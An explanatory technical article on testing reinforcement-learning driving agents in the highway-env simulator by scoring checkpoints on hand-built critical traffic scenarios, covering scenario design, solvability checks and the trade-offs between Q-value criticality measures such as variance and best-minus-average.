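# Testing learned driving policies on hand-made critical scenarios and tracking criticality during training

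## What the test measures

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Driving agents usually train in a simulator. One test for these agents uses a handful of dangerous traffic situations built by hand. The tester presents the same situations to copies of the agent from successive stages of its training. For each copy, the tester records criticality, which is how much the choice of action matters in those situations according to the agent's own estimates.

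The test measures whether an agent has kept what it learned about rare dangerous situations. A high, steady average reward does not show this, because these situations make up a small share of all driving and forgetting them would hardly change the average. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) trained one highway-driving agent for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. The first crashed once per 700 timesteps and the second once per 640. Despite this seemingly small difference, the second agent failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first handled. Both agents drove among slower cars and could only steer, so they often met crashes that no action could prevent, which probably masked part of the gap between them.

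In their 2025 conference paper *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues argue that monitoring performance alone is not enough, because a trustworthy agent should also stay aware of what wrong actions lead to. This awareness matters more when the car meets something new and has to weigh its options again. While the traffic resembles the training traffic, a car that always brakes in time arguably has less need of an accurate estimate of what would happen if it didn't.

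### The driving agent

The example throughout is highway-env, the open-source driving simulator that the 2025 study used. Edouard Leurent published it in 2018. By default, the agent's car shares a straight four-lane road with fifty other vehicles, and the agent makes one decision per second.

A *state* is the traffic situation at one moment. The agent receives it as a table of numbers. In the default form described in highway-env's *Observations*, the table has one row per vehicle, starting with the agent's own car, and gives positions and speeds along and across the road. It leaves out vehicles behind the agent's car. An *action* is one of the five options in highway-env's *Actions*: lane left, idle, lane right, faster, slower. Built-in controllers do the steering and acceleration. An impossible action, such as moving right from the rightmost lane, counts as idle.

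The *reward* is a number that the simulator computes after each action. The source code of highway-env adds up to 0.4 for speed (nothing at 20 metres per second, the full amount at 30) and up to 0.1 for keeping right, subtracts 1 for a crash, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. A car in the rightmost lane at 25 metres per second therefore earns (0.2 + 0.1 + 1) / 1.5, or about 0.87, for each second without a crash, and 0.2 for the second in which it crashes. highway-env's *Rewards* explains that the rescaling avoids negative rewards because they might teach an agent to crash early just to stop the losses.

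An *episode* is one simulated drive, which ends at a crash or after 40 seconds. A crash lowers the total reward mostly because the car can't collect any more reward afterwards. How much that future reward counts depends on the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once per step of delay. The 2025 study used Stable-Baselines3's *DQN* for training on the highway. Its default γ is 0.99, at which a reward ten seconds away keeps about 90 per cent of its value.

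The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting in state s with action a.

A *critical scenario* is a state in which some available actions lead to a crash and at least one does not. In one example, the agent's car is in the rightmost lane at 25 metres per second, with thirty seconds of the episode left. A car ahead is doing 20 metres per second and is so close that the agent will crash within a second unless it brakes now. Another car, half a length ahead in the next lane, blocks a move left. If the agent brakes and then follows at 20 metres per second for the rest of the episode, it earns a reward of about 0.73 per second, or roughly 19 in total after discounting. The other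 four actions, including lane right, which counts as idle here, each lead to a crash within the second and earn about 0.2.

Nobody can tabulate such values for every arrangement of traffic. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, is a neural network that takes the state as input and puts out one estimated Q-value for each action. Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Training corrects the estimate for an action that the agent took by moving it towards a target, the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the state that followed:

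r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

After a crash there is no following state, so the target is the reward alone. Training therefore directly corrects the estimates only for actions the agent has tried, so the agent doesn't always follow its policy during training. Under *ε-greedy exploration*, it takes a random action with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Training typically starts with ε at 1, so that every action is random, and then lowers it. By default, Stable-Baselines3 lowers ε to 0.05 over the first tenth of training.

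Each step of experience (state, action, reward, next state) goes into the *replay buffer*, a store of limited size from which the software draws random samples to train the network. Once the buffer is full, new experience replaces the oldest.

The tester can't answer their question from the reward curve because the policy depends only on which action has the highest estimate. An agent that puts braking at 19 will brake and earn the same reward whether it puts every other action at 0.2 or at 18.9. In the second case, though, a slight error in its estimates would be enough to send it into the car ahead.

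A *run* (a "trial" in the 2025 study) is one complete training of an agent from one random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of chance events. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the agent's network saved at a known point in a run. Stable-Baselines3 has a separate command for saving the replay buffer, so a tester who also wants to know what the agent had recently experienced has to save the buffer too.

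### The procedure in outline

The tester builds a few critical scenarios by hand, fixing every vehicle's position and speed. She then trains several agents in ordinary traffic, each from its own random seed, and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. She gives each checkpoint each scenario as input and computes the criticality from the estimated Q-values of all the actions. For each scenario, she plots the average criticality over the runs, and its spread, against training episodes. The 2025 study calls this an Evolution of Criticality plot, or EC-plot. She looks for curves that rise and stay high, and for curves that rise and then fall. Finally, she lets the checkpoints drive from the scenarios, with random actions switched off, to see whether the car's behaviour supports her interpretation of the curves.

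The method does not require large resources. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues used four scenarios and trained five agents for each of two ways of lowering ε. Their highway training ran for 50,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 episodes. Scoring a checkpoint takes one pass through the network per scenario and no driving.

### Two meanings of criticality

Much of the literature on automated driving uses the word criticality for physical danger. In their review of criticality measures, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) take it to mean "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued", though they warn that neither researchers nor industry agree on a definition. One familiar measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles are predicted to collide. The measures in the review treat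 each road user as a black box. They use quantities such as position and speed and leave out how a driver or driving program interprets the situation, so *traffic danger* is a clearer name for what they capture.

In the test, criticality means how much the choice of action matters in a state. The standard measure is the variance of the agent's estimated Q-values across its five actions. This variance is computed from the network's output, so it can differ between two agents in the same traffic.

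Criticality can be near zero even when traffic danger is extremely high. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second a few metres behind a stationary lorry, with both sides blocked, all five actions end in the same crash. Their Q-values are therefore about equally low, and an agent that estimates them accurately shows almost no criticality.

If traffic danger falls when the tester lets successive checkpoints drive on from a scenario, the car is keeping out of trouble better than before. A fall in criticality at the start of the scenario calls for more suspicion. Every vehicle stands in the same place at every checkpoint, so the traffic danger at that instant is constant and only the network has changed. In the example above, a checkpoint that assigns 19 to braking and 0.2 to each of the other actions separates the one good action from the bad ones. If a later checkpoint assigns all five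 actions values near 19, the variance has almost vanished and the agent can barely tell braking from crashing.

That is one possible reading of a fall, and the curve alone can't confirm it. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues concede that high variance may reflect the network's uncertainty instead of criticality, in which case a later fall might just be early noise dying down. Quick estimates from an agent's own output can also be wrong in either direction, as Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) point out in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. They therefore define *true criticality* as the drop in expected reward when random actions replace the agent's own for a set number of steps, and measure it with simulated drives, or *rollouts*.

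### Where the idea came from

Spielberg and Azaria (2019) introduced the term "criticality" in the sense that the test uses in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, but their aim was to help agents learn faster, not to test them. They used a driving lesson as their model. An instructor sees an obstacle and tells the student to watch out, without saying whether to brake or steer. If the car then hits the obstacle, the student knows which moment to think back to. In their algorithm, a human trainer gives each state a criticality between 0 and 1. The algorithm adds these numbers up along the drive and corrects an earlier estimate once the sum reaches 1, so a single update can span a long stretch where the choice of action makes no difference.

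They also noted that a car on an empty, straight road seems to be in no critical state, yet a driver who suddenly wrenches the wheel will hit a wall. In a later version, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) observe that the variance may still be low there, since most actions, such as a small change of speed, have no real consequences. They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. Criticality then depends on both the state and the policy, and may change as the agent improves. Their example is a chance at a three-point shot in basketball, which matters more to a professional, who will probably score, than to a novice, who will probably miss. The unweighted variance also depends on the policy, because a Q-value takes into account everything the agent does after the first action.

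Huang and colleagues used critical states to study trust in driving agents. They note that slight changes in a car's speed or position hardly matter on an empty stretch of highway but matter a great deal when the vehicle directly in front brakes hard. They showed people ten situations that each of their two driving agents rated as critical, along with what the agent did there, and asked in which situations they would take over the wheel. These participants chose to take over significantly more often from the worse agent. Participants who had instead seen a minute of ordinary driving or a random selection of situations did not make that distinction. Huang and colleagues left open whether anyone should trust an agent that performs very well but has the wrong critical states. They suspected not, because such an agent probably fails somewhere outside its training conditions.

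Both lines of work looked at an agent's critical states at one point in its training or used criticality to aid learning. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues tracked criticality on fixed scenarios throughout training, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They also hypothesized that the estimates stay meaningful only if the agent visits critical states often enough and tries different actions there, including wrong ones.

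## Designing the critical scenarios by hand

A low criticality curve is informative only if a crash in the scene is both possible and avoidable, and the network has information about the danger. The tester has to check these conditions before scoring any checkpoint.

### The four scenarios in the 2025 study

In each of the four highway scenes that Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues used, several other vehicles restrict the car under test, which testers call the *ego vehicle*, or ego. The paper presents the scenes as drawings with short captions and gives no positions or speeds. To rebuild the scenes exactly, a reader would have to look for those numbers in the linked code repository. The captions describe how the ego can escape, but the reader has to infer most of what happens if it takes other actions.

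In scenario 1, the ego vehicle can either overtake the vehicles ahead on the right or pass slowly between them. The "lane right" action is therefore probably safe, and so is "slower" if slowing down lets the ego through the gap. Accelerating presumably ends in a crash.

The only way out of Scenario 2 is to pass between the vehicles in front, and none of the agent's five actions corresponds directly to this. Depending on where the gap is, the ego might reach it by staying in its lane or by changing lanes at the right moment, so the caption is not enough to determine which first actions are safe.

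Scenario 3 is the simplest. The ego vehicle has to overtake on the right or slow down, so two of the five actions resolve the situation, while continuing as before presumably does not.

In scenario 4, the ego has vehicles in front of it and behind it. It has to pass between the ones in front without slowing down, or the ones behind will hit it.

The scenarios are sensibly varied. An agent that has learned only to brake when in doubt would get through scenario 3 and crash in scenario 4. But scenario 4 works only if the network receives information about the cars behind, and highway-env's default observation leaves out cars well behind the ego. The paper doesn't report its observation settings. If the study used the default, the network may have received much the same input with and without those cars, in which case training could not have taught the agent that slowing down was dangerous in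 this particular scene.

### From a description to one scene

Engineers who test automated vehicles often start with a description in words, called a functional scenario. They turn it into parameter ranges, called a logical scenario, and then pick one value from each range to get a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) divides a scenario into a static part, which covers the road and the number of moving objects, and a dynamic part, which covers how those objects move. For example, the ego might be driving fast in the rightmost lane behind a slower car, with another car blocking the lane to its left. The static part here is a straight road with two other cars. The dynamic part needs at least five starting values: the speeds of all three cars and the distances of the other two from the ego.

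*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) treats each such value as one dimension of a space and divides every range into equal parts. With ten parts per range, the five values already give 100,000 combinations, and adding another car with its own speed and distance multiplies that by a hundred. Chu and colleagues note that critical cases are sparse in such large spaces, so scenarios picked at random are mostly harmless.

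The ranges should suit the vehicle under test. Li and colleagues complain that most researchers choose them by hand without checking whether the vehicle could cope, given the conditions it was built for. For an agent trained in highway-env, those conditions are roughly the speeds and spacings of its training traffic. For the wider safety process, Li and colleagues mention two standards, ISO/PAS 21448 and UL 4600, which provide conceptual frameworks for making safety assessments and tests more valid.

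Time to collision and required braking are useful for choosing the final values. If d is the gap between the bumpers, Δv is the speed difference and the car ahead holds its speed, then

time to collision = d / Δv

required braking = Δv² / (2d).

The second formula is a special case of one that Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive in *ScenePilot* for two cars that are both braking, where the difference between the two decelerations replaces the ego's own. A tester should look at both time to collision and required deceleration, because scenes with the same time to collision can differ in difficulty. At two seconds to collision, a speed difference of 5 m/s requires braking at 1.25 m/s², and a difference of 10 m/s requires 2.5 m/s².

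### Setting up the scene in highway-env

To build a scene, the tester removes highway-env's usual traffic from the road, puts each car in a lane at a chosen position and speed, and generates the observation. The cars have to move only when she checks whether the scene is fair.

Some of the simulator's defaults can make a scene differ from what the tester intended. The simulator measures positions from the centre of each car, and its cars are five metres long. If the tester enters positions 20 metres apart, the gap is only 15 metres. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the required braking is then 3.3 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s². Ruan and colleagues subtract the vehicles' dimensions from the distance between their centres.

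The action "slower" moves the ego's target speed down a step rather than setting a braking force, and "faster" moves it up. A built-in controller then brings the car to the new speed. The default target speeds are 20, 25 and 30 metres per second, so an ego at 30 has to choose "slower" in two consecutive decisions, one second apart, to get down to 20, while "faster" has no effect. When the tester sets the ego's speed, she should also set its target speed. Otherwise the controller will bring the speed back towards the old target even if the agent chooses "idle".

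The default observation table has five rows, one for the ego and one for each of the four nearest cars it includes. In a scene with six other cars, at least two are missing from the table. The tester can turn on an option that adds cars behind the ego, but must do so before training because the network learns from the same table.

The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which computes a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. A separate rule handles lane changes. Cars under this model start to brake without a reaction delay. The agent learns its Q-values in this traffic, so their correctness should be judged against it. Suppose the tester scripts a car behind the ego to hold its speed whatever happens. Slowing down then ends in a crash, whereas in training the car behind always braked. If the agent shows low criticality in this scene,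 it may simply have learned its training traffic well. The tester should check each scene under the traffic rules used in training, or include the scripted behaviour in training too.

### A worked example

The ego is in the rightmost lane at 30 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 20. The time to collision is 20 / 10, or 2 seconds, and the required braking is 100 / 40, or 2.5 m/s². If the ego brakes at that rate, it takes four seconds to match the other car's speed. It travels 100 metres in that time and the car ahead travels 80, so the 20-metre gap is just used up. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake about three times as hard, so the situation is serious but manageable.

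A third car drives level with the ego in the lane to the left, also at 30 metres per second, so moving left causes a crash. There is no lane to the right, so "slower" is the only action that avoids a crash.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each "slower" reduces the speed evenly by 5 metres per second over one second. (The real controller brakes harder at first and more gently later.) The ego closes 7.5 metres on the car ahead in the first second and 2.5 metres in the next, then follows it with a 10-metre gap. If the ego idles for just one decision, or one second, before braking, it closes 10 metres in that second and another 10 while braking, so it just touches the car ahead.

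A follower now drives 12 metres behind the ego, also at 30 metres per second. Its driver copies the ego's braking after a reaction time of one second. This delay shortens the gap by 10 metres, which is one second times the 10 metres per second by which the ego slows down. The gap shrinks by the same amount whether the ego brakes gently or hard, provided the follower eventually brakes in the same way.

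| Time | Ego's speed | Gap ahead | Time to collision ahead | Follower's speed | Gap behind | Time to collision behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 20 m | 2.0 s | 30 m/s | 12 m | not closing |
| 1 s | 25 m/s | 12.5 m | 2.5 s | 30 m/s | 9.5 m | 1.9 s |
| 2 s | 20 m/s | 10 m | not closing | 25 m/s | 4.5 m | 0.9 s |
| 3 s | 20 m/s | 10 m | not closing | 20 m/s | 2 m | not closing |

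At the start, the only danger is in front. After one second of braking, the follower is the more urgent threat. After two seconds, the danger in front has gone, but a rear collision is less than a second away. The ego avoids the collision because the follower brakes too, and the two end up 2 metres apart.

With the follower only 8 metres behind at the start, the same manoeuvre ends in a rear collision just after the two-second mark. Carrying on means hitting the car in front, and moving left means hitting the car alongside. The ego might still escape by slowing down just once, to 25. The gap to the follower would then shrink by only 5 metres, to 3. The car alongside would pull ahead, and after two seconds its rear bumper would be 2.5 metres in front of the ego. There might then be just enough room to move in behind it before the ego reached the slower car 7.5 metres ahead. It is hard to tell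 by inspection whether the simulated car changes lanes quickly enough, so the tester needs a search.

This follower would behave differently under highway-env's default traffic model, the Intelligent Driver Model. In that model, each car's target gap grows with its speed, so a car 12 metres behind at 30 metres per second would start to fall back at once, before the ego had braked. To keep the danger from behind, the tester has to script the follower's delay, which has the consequences for training described above.

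### Checking that the scene is fair

The tester first needs to confirm that at least one sequence of actions gets the ego vehicle through the scenario safely. She copies the simulator's state and tries each of the five actions, then tries all five again from each resulting state, and so on. Three decisions give 125 possible drives and six give 15,625, though many end early in a crash.

The search must run until no car is closing on another in a way that threatens the ego. Suppose the gap in the example (without the follower) is 15 metres and the car ahead is travelling at 19 metres per second instead of 20. The ego's lowest target speed is 20, so after two seconds of braking it is 3 metres behind and still closing, and it will crash three seconds later unless it moves left. A search over three decisions would accept braking as a complete solution, although braking only delays the crash long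 enough for a lane change.

Li and colleagues define one test case as more critical than another on the same road if its safe policies are a subset of the other's. A tester can tighten a scene by moving cars closer, as with the follower and the ego in the example, or by changing their speeds. As the scene tightens, the set of safe policies shrinks until it is empty. After that, a tester can learn nothing about the driver from the test, and Li and colleagues call a failure there a *false rejection*.

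Ruan and colleagues locate the limit differently, with a feasibility score calculated from how hard the vehicles can brake and how far they can swerve in the time available. In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a network on 300,000 recorded interactions to estimate the region from which the ego can still theoretically avoid a crash. Either method could overestimate which crashes a highway-env agent can avoid, because the agent chooses among five actions once per second and can't do everything that a car's tyres and brakes allow. A search over the agent's own actions locates the limit more directly.

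Letting a trained agent attempt the scene can't replace the search, because a crash might only show that this agent drives badly. Similarly, Cui and colleagues point out that data from a fixed driving policy reveal only part of their region of avoidable crashes. Li and colleagues warn that a reference controller may miss solvable scenes that are beyond its abilities.

At least one available action must lead to a crash. Under a strict version of this requirement, the crash happens whatever the ego does afterwards, which can be checked with data already in the search. A looser version would also include actions that the ego can easily correct a second later. For any agent that does correct them, these actions have almost the same Q-value as the best action, so low criticality would be the correct result.

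The "idle" action should also be unsafe in at least some of the scenes, as it is in the worked example. Li and colleagues call a scenario irrelevant if the ego can pass it without changing its initial speed. In their example, a car joins a main road at the same speed as a car already on it, and each counts as occupying the junction within 5 metres of the merge point. If their distances to that point differ by more than 10 metres, the joining car gets through even if its driver pays no attention. Such scenarios are less of a problem for the criticality score, which uses the Q-values of all five actions. But when the tester later lets the checkpoints drive, an agent that never reacts will pass every scene in which idling is safe.

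Next, the tester inspects the observation. For each car that blocks an exit, the tester can delete it, regenerate the table and see whether the numbers change. If they don't, the network receives no information that the exit is blocked. Published test benches can have this problem too. Ruan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on SafeBench, whose standard learned drivers receive just four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the speed, the turning rate and whether there is a vehicle in front. Such a driver gets little or no warning of a car approaching from the side, so a crash may be due to missing information rather than a bad choice.

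Small changes in position shouldn't change whether an action is safe. The worked example fails this check. If the car ahead is one metre further away, the ego can idle for a second, brake for two, and stop closing on it with a metre to spare, so "idle" changes from fatal to safe. A gap of 15 metres is much better, because prompt braking leaves 5 metres to spare, while a one-second delay would need 5 metres more than the ego has. The tester can then move the car ahead by up to 4 metres in either direction without changing which first actions are safe. She should also vary the speeds and the other cars' positions, repeating the search each time.

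Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, found the same sensitivity in computer-generated scenes, where a slight shift at the start could change which driver was at fault. They also discard any scene in which the ego and the added vehicle collide within the first second, on the grounds that this leaves no time to observe the danger. For an agent that decides once per second, I would be less strict, as

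 long as the first decision can still prevent the crash.

Keeping only the hardest version of each scene can miss failures, because an agent that copes with it may still fail easier versions. Li and colleagues found this with most of the eight open autopilots they tested. A tester with time to spare could keep versions of the example with gaps of 12, 15 and 18 metres and plot a curve for each.

### Hand-made or generated scenes

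Designing scenes by hand yields only a handful, whereas software can generate thousands. Most generators search for traffic that makes a particular driver crash, but many of the crashes they find are of little use. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents produced by one tool, AV-Fuzzer, in which 151 were attributed to the surrounding vehicles. Another tool, DoppelTest, generated 330 scenarios with 52 accidents, of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that didn't affect the ego vehicle's driving.

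Cui and colleagues compared generators on how many crashes they caused and how many of their scenes a driver could survive. On Waymo driving data, ADV-BMT had the highest crash rate, at 91.5 per cent of scenes, when the ego replayed its recorded path. When a planner that could react controlled the ego, it got through only 32.4 per cent of scenes. With the team's own generator, SaFeR, the crash rate was 76.1 per cent and the planner got through 86.5 per cent of scenes. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's crashes were theoretically unavoidable. That goes a little too far, because one planner's failure doesn't prove that no driver could have escaped, but the gap is large enough to make a solvability check worthwhile.

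ScenePilot, the generator by Ruan and colleagues, searches for scenes that are physically solvable but in which the driver still crashes. It trains the surrounding vehicles by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for putting the ego vehicle at risk and correcting them when a crash becomes unavoidable. Across eight types of traffic situation, its scenes caused crashes in 89.3 per cent of runs, against 83.1 per cent for the next best generator. These runs used SafeBench's learned drivers with their four-number input, so some of the crashes may reflect what the drivers couldn't perceive. The difficulty of a generated scene also depends heavily on the driver. In a separate experiment with 100 left-turn scenes, the crash rate ranged from 11 per cent for the CARLA simulator's autopilot to 88 per cent for one of the learned drivers.

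A test that follows one agent through training needs the same scenes at every checkpoint, but a generator that targets the final checkpoint will produce scenes that exploit that checkpoint's weaknesses. Wu and colleagues report that their generator mainly finds the failures of the driving policy it trained against and doesn't transfer to other policies. A curve drawn from such scenes could fall at the end partly because the tester selected them for the agent's final mistakes. Hand-made scenes avoid this problem if the tester fixes them before training starts. They are also easy to understand, so when a curve falls, the tester knows which car the agent has stopped taking into account, or at least which cars to examine.

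Hand-made scenarios cover too few situations. Wu and colleagues describe them as precise but impossible to scale, and Chu and colleagues object that expert-built scenarios depend on knowledge of one domain. Four scenes can't represent highway driving, and they contain only the dangers their designer thought of. The captions in the 2025 study include no mention, for example, of a car cutting in or a car far ahead braking suddenly.

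A designer's first idea for a dangerous scene is often to place other cars very close to the ego, but this can produce many collisions that are not the ego's fault. Wu and colleagues made an existing generator, SceneControl, place an extra vehicle within 10 metres of the ego, with a destination within 10 metres of the ego's own. Averaged over twelve combinations of driving programs, the ego was involved in a collision in 9.07 per cent of the resulting scenes but was at fault in only 0.87 per cent. Their own generator, which learned where to place the vehicle, produced fewer than half as many collisions (4.20 per cent) but slightly more that were the ego's fault (0.97 per cent). They also report that close placement produced a single failure mode and missed dangers that develop from further away.

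They don't count failure modes, and SceneControl's scenes were less realistic in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of close placement. Still, the warning applies to hand-made scenes. If every scene has a car a few metres from the bumper, the tester can't tell whether the agent recognises a danger four or five seconds away. At least one scene should start with a larger gap and a larger speed difference, provided the search confirms that the first action still matters.

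A tester can also get more scenes to choose from without training a generator. She sets the ranges by hand, has a computer draw random scenes from them, and keeps those that pass the checks. Wu and colleagues found that their untuned generator needed about eight times as many samples to match the tuned one on near-collisions and on crashes that were the ego's fault. Drawing that many extra samples is manageable for someone who needs ten scenes from a simple simulator. She can then choose scenes that differ in how the ego can avoid a crash, including some she would probably not have thought of herself, and use the same set throughout training.

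## Choosing a measure of criticality

For each scene, the network puts out five estimated Q-values, and the tester needs one number to plot. The usual choice is their variance, the average squared distance from their mean:

C(s) = (1/5) · Σₐ (Q(s, a) − Q̄(s))²

Here Q̄(s) is the mean of the five Q-values in state s. C is zero if all five Q-values are equal and grows as they spread out. Some software libraries divide by 4 instead of 5 by default, which makes every result a quarter larger, so the tester should check which divisor her library uses before comparing her figures with anyone else's.

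In their first paper, Spielberg and Azaria suggested making criticality proportional to the variance of the optimal Q-values, which are the Q-values of the best possible policy. Nobody knows these for highway traffic, and Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues use the agent's own estimates instead.

### Where the variance comes from

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derive the formula from a question about uncertainty. Let G be the *return*, the total discounted reward that the agent actually collects from state s onwards. Before the agent acts, G could take many values, partly because the action is still open and partly because the rest of the drive is unpredictable. Karino and colleagues define the importance of a state as the amount by which choosing an action reduces the variance of G:

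importance(s) = Var[G | s] − Eₐ(Var[G | s, a])

The last term is the variance that remains once the action is fixed, averaged over the actions. By a standard identity, the law of total variance,

Var[G | s] = Eₐ(Var[G | s, a]) + Varₐ(E[G | s, a]).

Substituting this into the definition cancels the remaining variance and leaves Varₐ(E[G | s, a]). The expected return of an action is its Q-value, so the importance of a state is the variance of its Q-values.

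For example, suppose braking yields a return of 10 or 6 with equal probability, and carrying on yields 4 or 0. If the agent picks between the two actions at random, the four returns are equally likely and their variance is 13. Once it has picked either action, the variance is 4. The choice therefore reduces the variance by 9, which is the variance of the two Q-values, 8 and 2.

The derivation needs a probability for each first action. Karino and colleagues give all first actions the same probability, so that none is ignored, and assume the agent follows its policy after that action.

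Their results suggest that the measure picks out sensible states. In a maze of 121 cells, divided by a cliff with a single gap, the variance was highest in the gap. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air, the variance was high when the paddle had to move at once to reach the ball, and lower when the paddle would hit the ball whatever the agent did next.

### Other measures on the same Q-values

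Several other formulas are in use. *Best minus worst* is

maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes its use in HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects important moments from an agent's behaviour to show to people. Huang and colleagues used *best minus average*,

maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q̄(s),

which is the expected cost of taking one random action instead of the best one. *Best minus second best* appears in *I Don't Think So* (2021), a method for showing people where two agents disagree, which credits it to Huber and colleagues (2020).

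The *entropy* of the policy uses action probabilities π(a | s) instead of Q-values:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) · ln π(a | s).

The entropy of the policy's action distribution is zero if the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln 5 (about 1.61), if all five actions are equally likely. Huang and colleagues also tried this measure, counting low-entropy states as critical because the policy gives most of the probability to a few actions there.

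The table shows all five measures for three invented states. The Q-values are listed in the order lane left, idle, lane right, faster, slower. A DQN that always takes the best action has zero entropy in every state, so the last column is calculated for a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to e^Q.

| State | Q-values | Variance | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best | Entropy |
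|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good actions | 2, 2, 8, 1, 7 | 8.4 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.61 |
| One good action | 8, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.16 |
| One bad action | 8, 8, 8, 8, 3 | 4.0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.40 |

Variance ranks the state with two good actions well above the state with only one. Most people would probably call the state with one good action more critical, since four of its five actions are bad. Variance also gives the same score, 4.0, to a state with one good action and a state with one bad action, even though a random choice goes wrong four times in five in the first and once in five in the second.

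The reason is easy to see when the Q-values take only two levels. If k of the five actions are good and the gap between good and bad is D, then

C = (k/5) · (1 − k/5) · D².

Swapping the numbers of good and bad actions changes nothing, and C is largest when they are as equal as possible.

This matters when plotting criticality over training. Suppose a network starts with the correct values 8, 3, 3, 3, 3 and then wrongly raises the values of the four bad actions to 8, one at a time. The variance rises from 4 to 6, stays at 6, returns to 4 and then drops to 0, while best minus average falls steadily from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0.

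Best minus average is therefore a useful second curve, although it gives the same score, 4, to the state with two good actions and the state with one. Best minus second best would separate them, but it is a poor choice for these tests because a dangerous scene often has two ways out, as in scenario 3 of the 2025 study. If both are about equally good, the score is near zero however bad the other three actions are.

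If the tester saves all five Q-values for each checkpoint and scene, she can compute any of these measures later without choosing one in advance. She can also see which action's value changed.

### What the scale of the rewards does

Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value but doesn't change which action is best, so the car drives exactly as before. The variance, however, quadruples, rising from 8.4 to 33.6 for the state with two good actions. The three difference measures and the square root of the variance only double. The square root also has the advantage of being in the same units as the reward.

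Adding a constant to every Q-value changes neither their variance nor the differences between them. Adding a constant to every reward does change both, because a car that crashes stops collecting the constant. highway-env's default rescaling of rewards includes such a constant. In the earlier example, where braking was worth about 19 and the other four actions 0.2, the variance is about 57. Without the rescaling, braking would be worth about 2.6 and the others −0.7, and the variance would be less than 2, even though braking is the only safe action in both cases.

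Criticality values from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the rewards and the discount match. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues regard the vertical scale of their plots as insignificant and ask readers to look at the trend. That is reasonable for comparing two agents trained on the same rewards, but the scale also shows roughly how far apart the Q-values can be. The vertical axes of their highway plots end at 0.5 and 0.4. With a variance of 0.5, the best and worst of five Q-values can differ by at most about 2.2, far less than the gap of nearly 19 in the example.

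A stronger discount could explain part of the difference. At γ = 0.8, the gap in the example would be only about 3.5. The paper gives no discount factor, so a reader can't tell whether the networks had learned the full penalty for a crash or a small part of it.

The variance can also grow because the agent drives better after the scene. Early in training, an agent might brake correctly and then crash four seconds later, which makes braking worth about 3. Once it can survive to the end of the episode, braking is worth 19. The other actions are worth 0.2 throughout, so with an accurate network the variance rises from a little over 1 to 57. The agent may have understood the immediate danger just as well at the start.

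### What normalisation hides

A tester might rescale the values to compare scenes or agents, but any rescaling discards information that the tester may be looking for in this test. Spielberg and Azaria suggest normalising the variance to lie between 0 and 1 because their algorithm requires it, and Karino and colleagues normalised their maze values to the same range for display.

Dividing each checkpoint's values by the largest value at that checkpoint always gives the most critical state a score of 1. The heatmap would look the same even if the network's variance had dropped to a hundredth of its former level in every state. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues show normalised heatmaps of a maze at four checkpoints but don't specify whether all four share a scale. If they don't, the maps can show that the gap in the cliff became less important relative to other places, but not how much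 criticality was left overall.

Rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 has the opposite fault. The curve for a scene whose variance stayed between 0.001 and 0.002 throughout training would seem to rise and fall as much as the curve for a scene whose variance went from 0 to 57 and back.

Dividing the variance by the squared gap between the best and worst action values makes the result independent of the reward scale, but it also hides whether a network still clearly recognizes the danger or has almost stopped recognizing it. The result is 0.16 both for a network that values braking at 19 and every other action at 0.2, and for one that values braking at 19 and every other action at 18.9.

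A rank is safer to use alongside the raw values than alone. In their larger experiments, Karino and colleagues count a state as critical if its variance is in the top tenth of recently visited states. A tester could similarly record where each scene ranks among a fixed set of ordinary traffic states scored by the same checkpoint. The rank doesn't change if all Q-values grow by the same factor. But it also doesn't change if the variance falls everywhere at once, so the tester should plot the raw values as well.

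### How much each action should count

Weighting all actions equally makes the variance depend on how many of the available actions are dangerous. Suppose the driver on Spielberg and Azaria's empty straight road has 100 wheel positions, of which 99 are worth 10 and one, a wild turn, is worth 0. The variance is 0.99. In an emergency with five available actions, one worth 10 and four worth 0, the variance is 16. The difference between the best and worst action values is 10 in both scenes, so using it as the measure would rate them equally critical.

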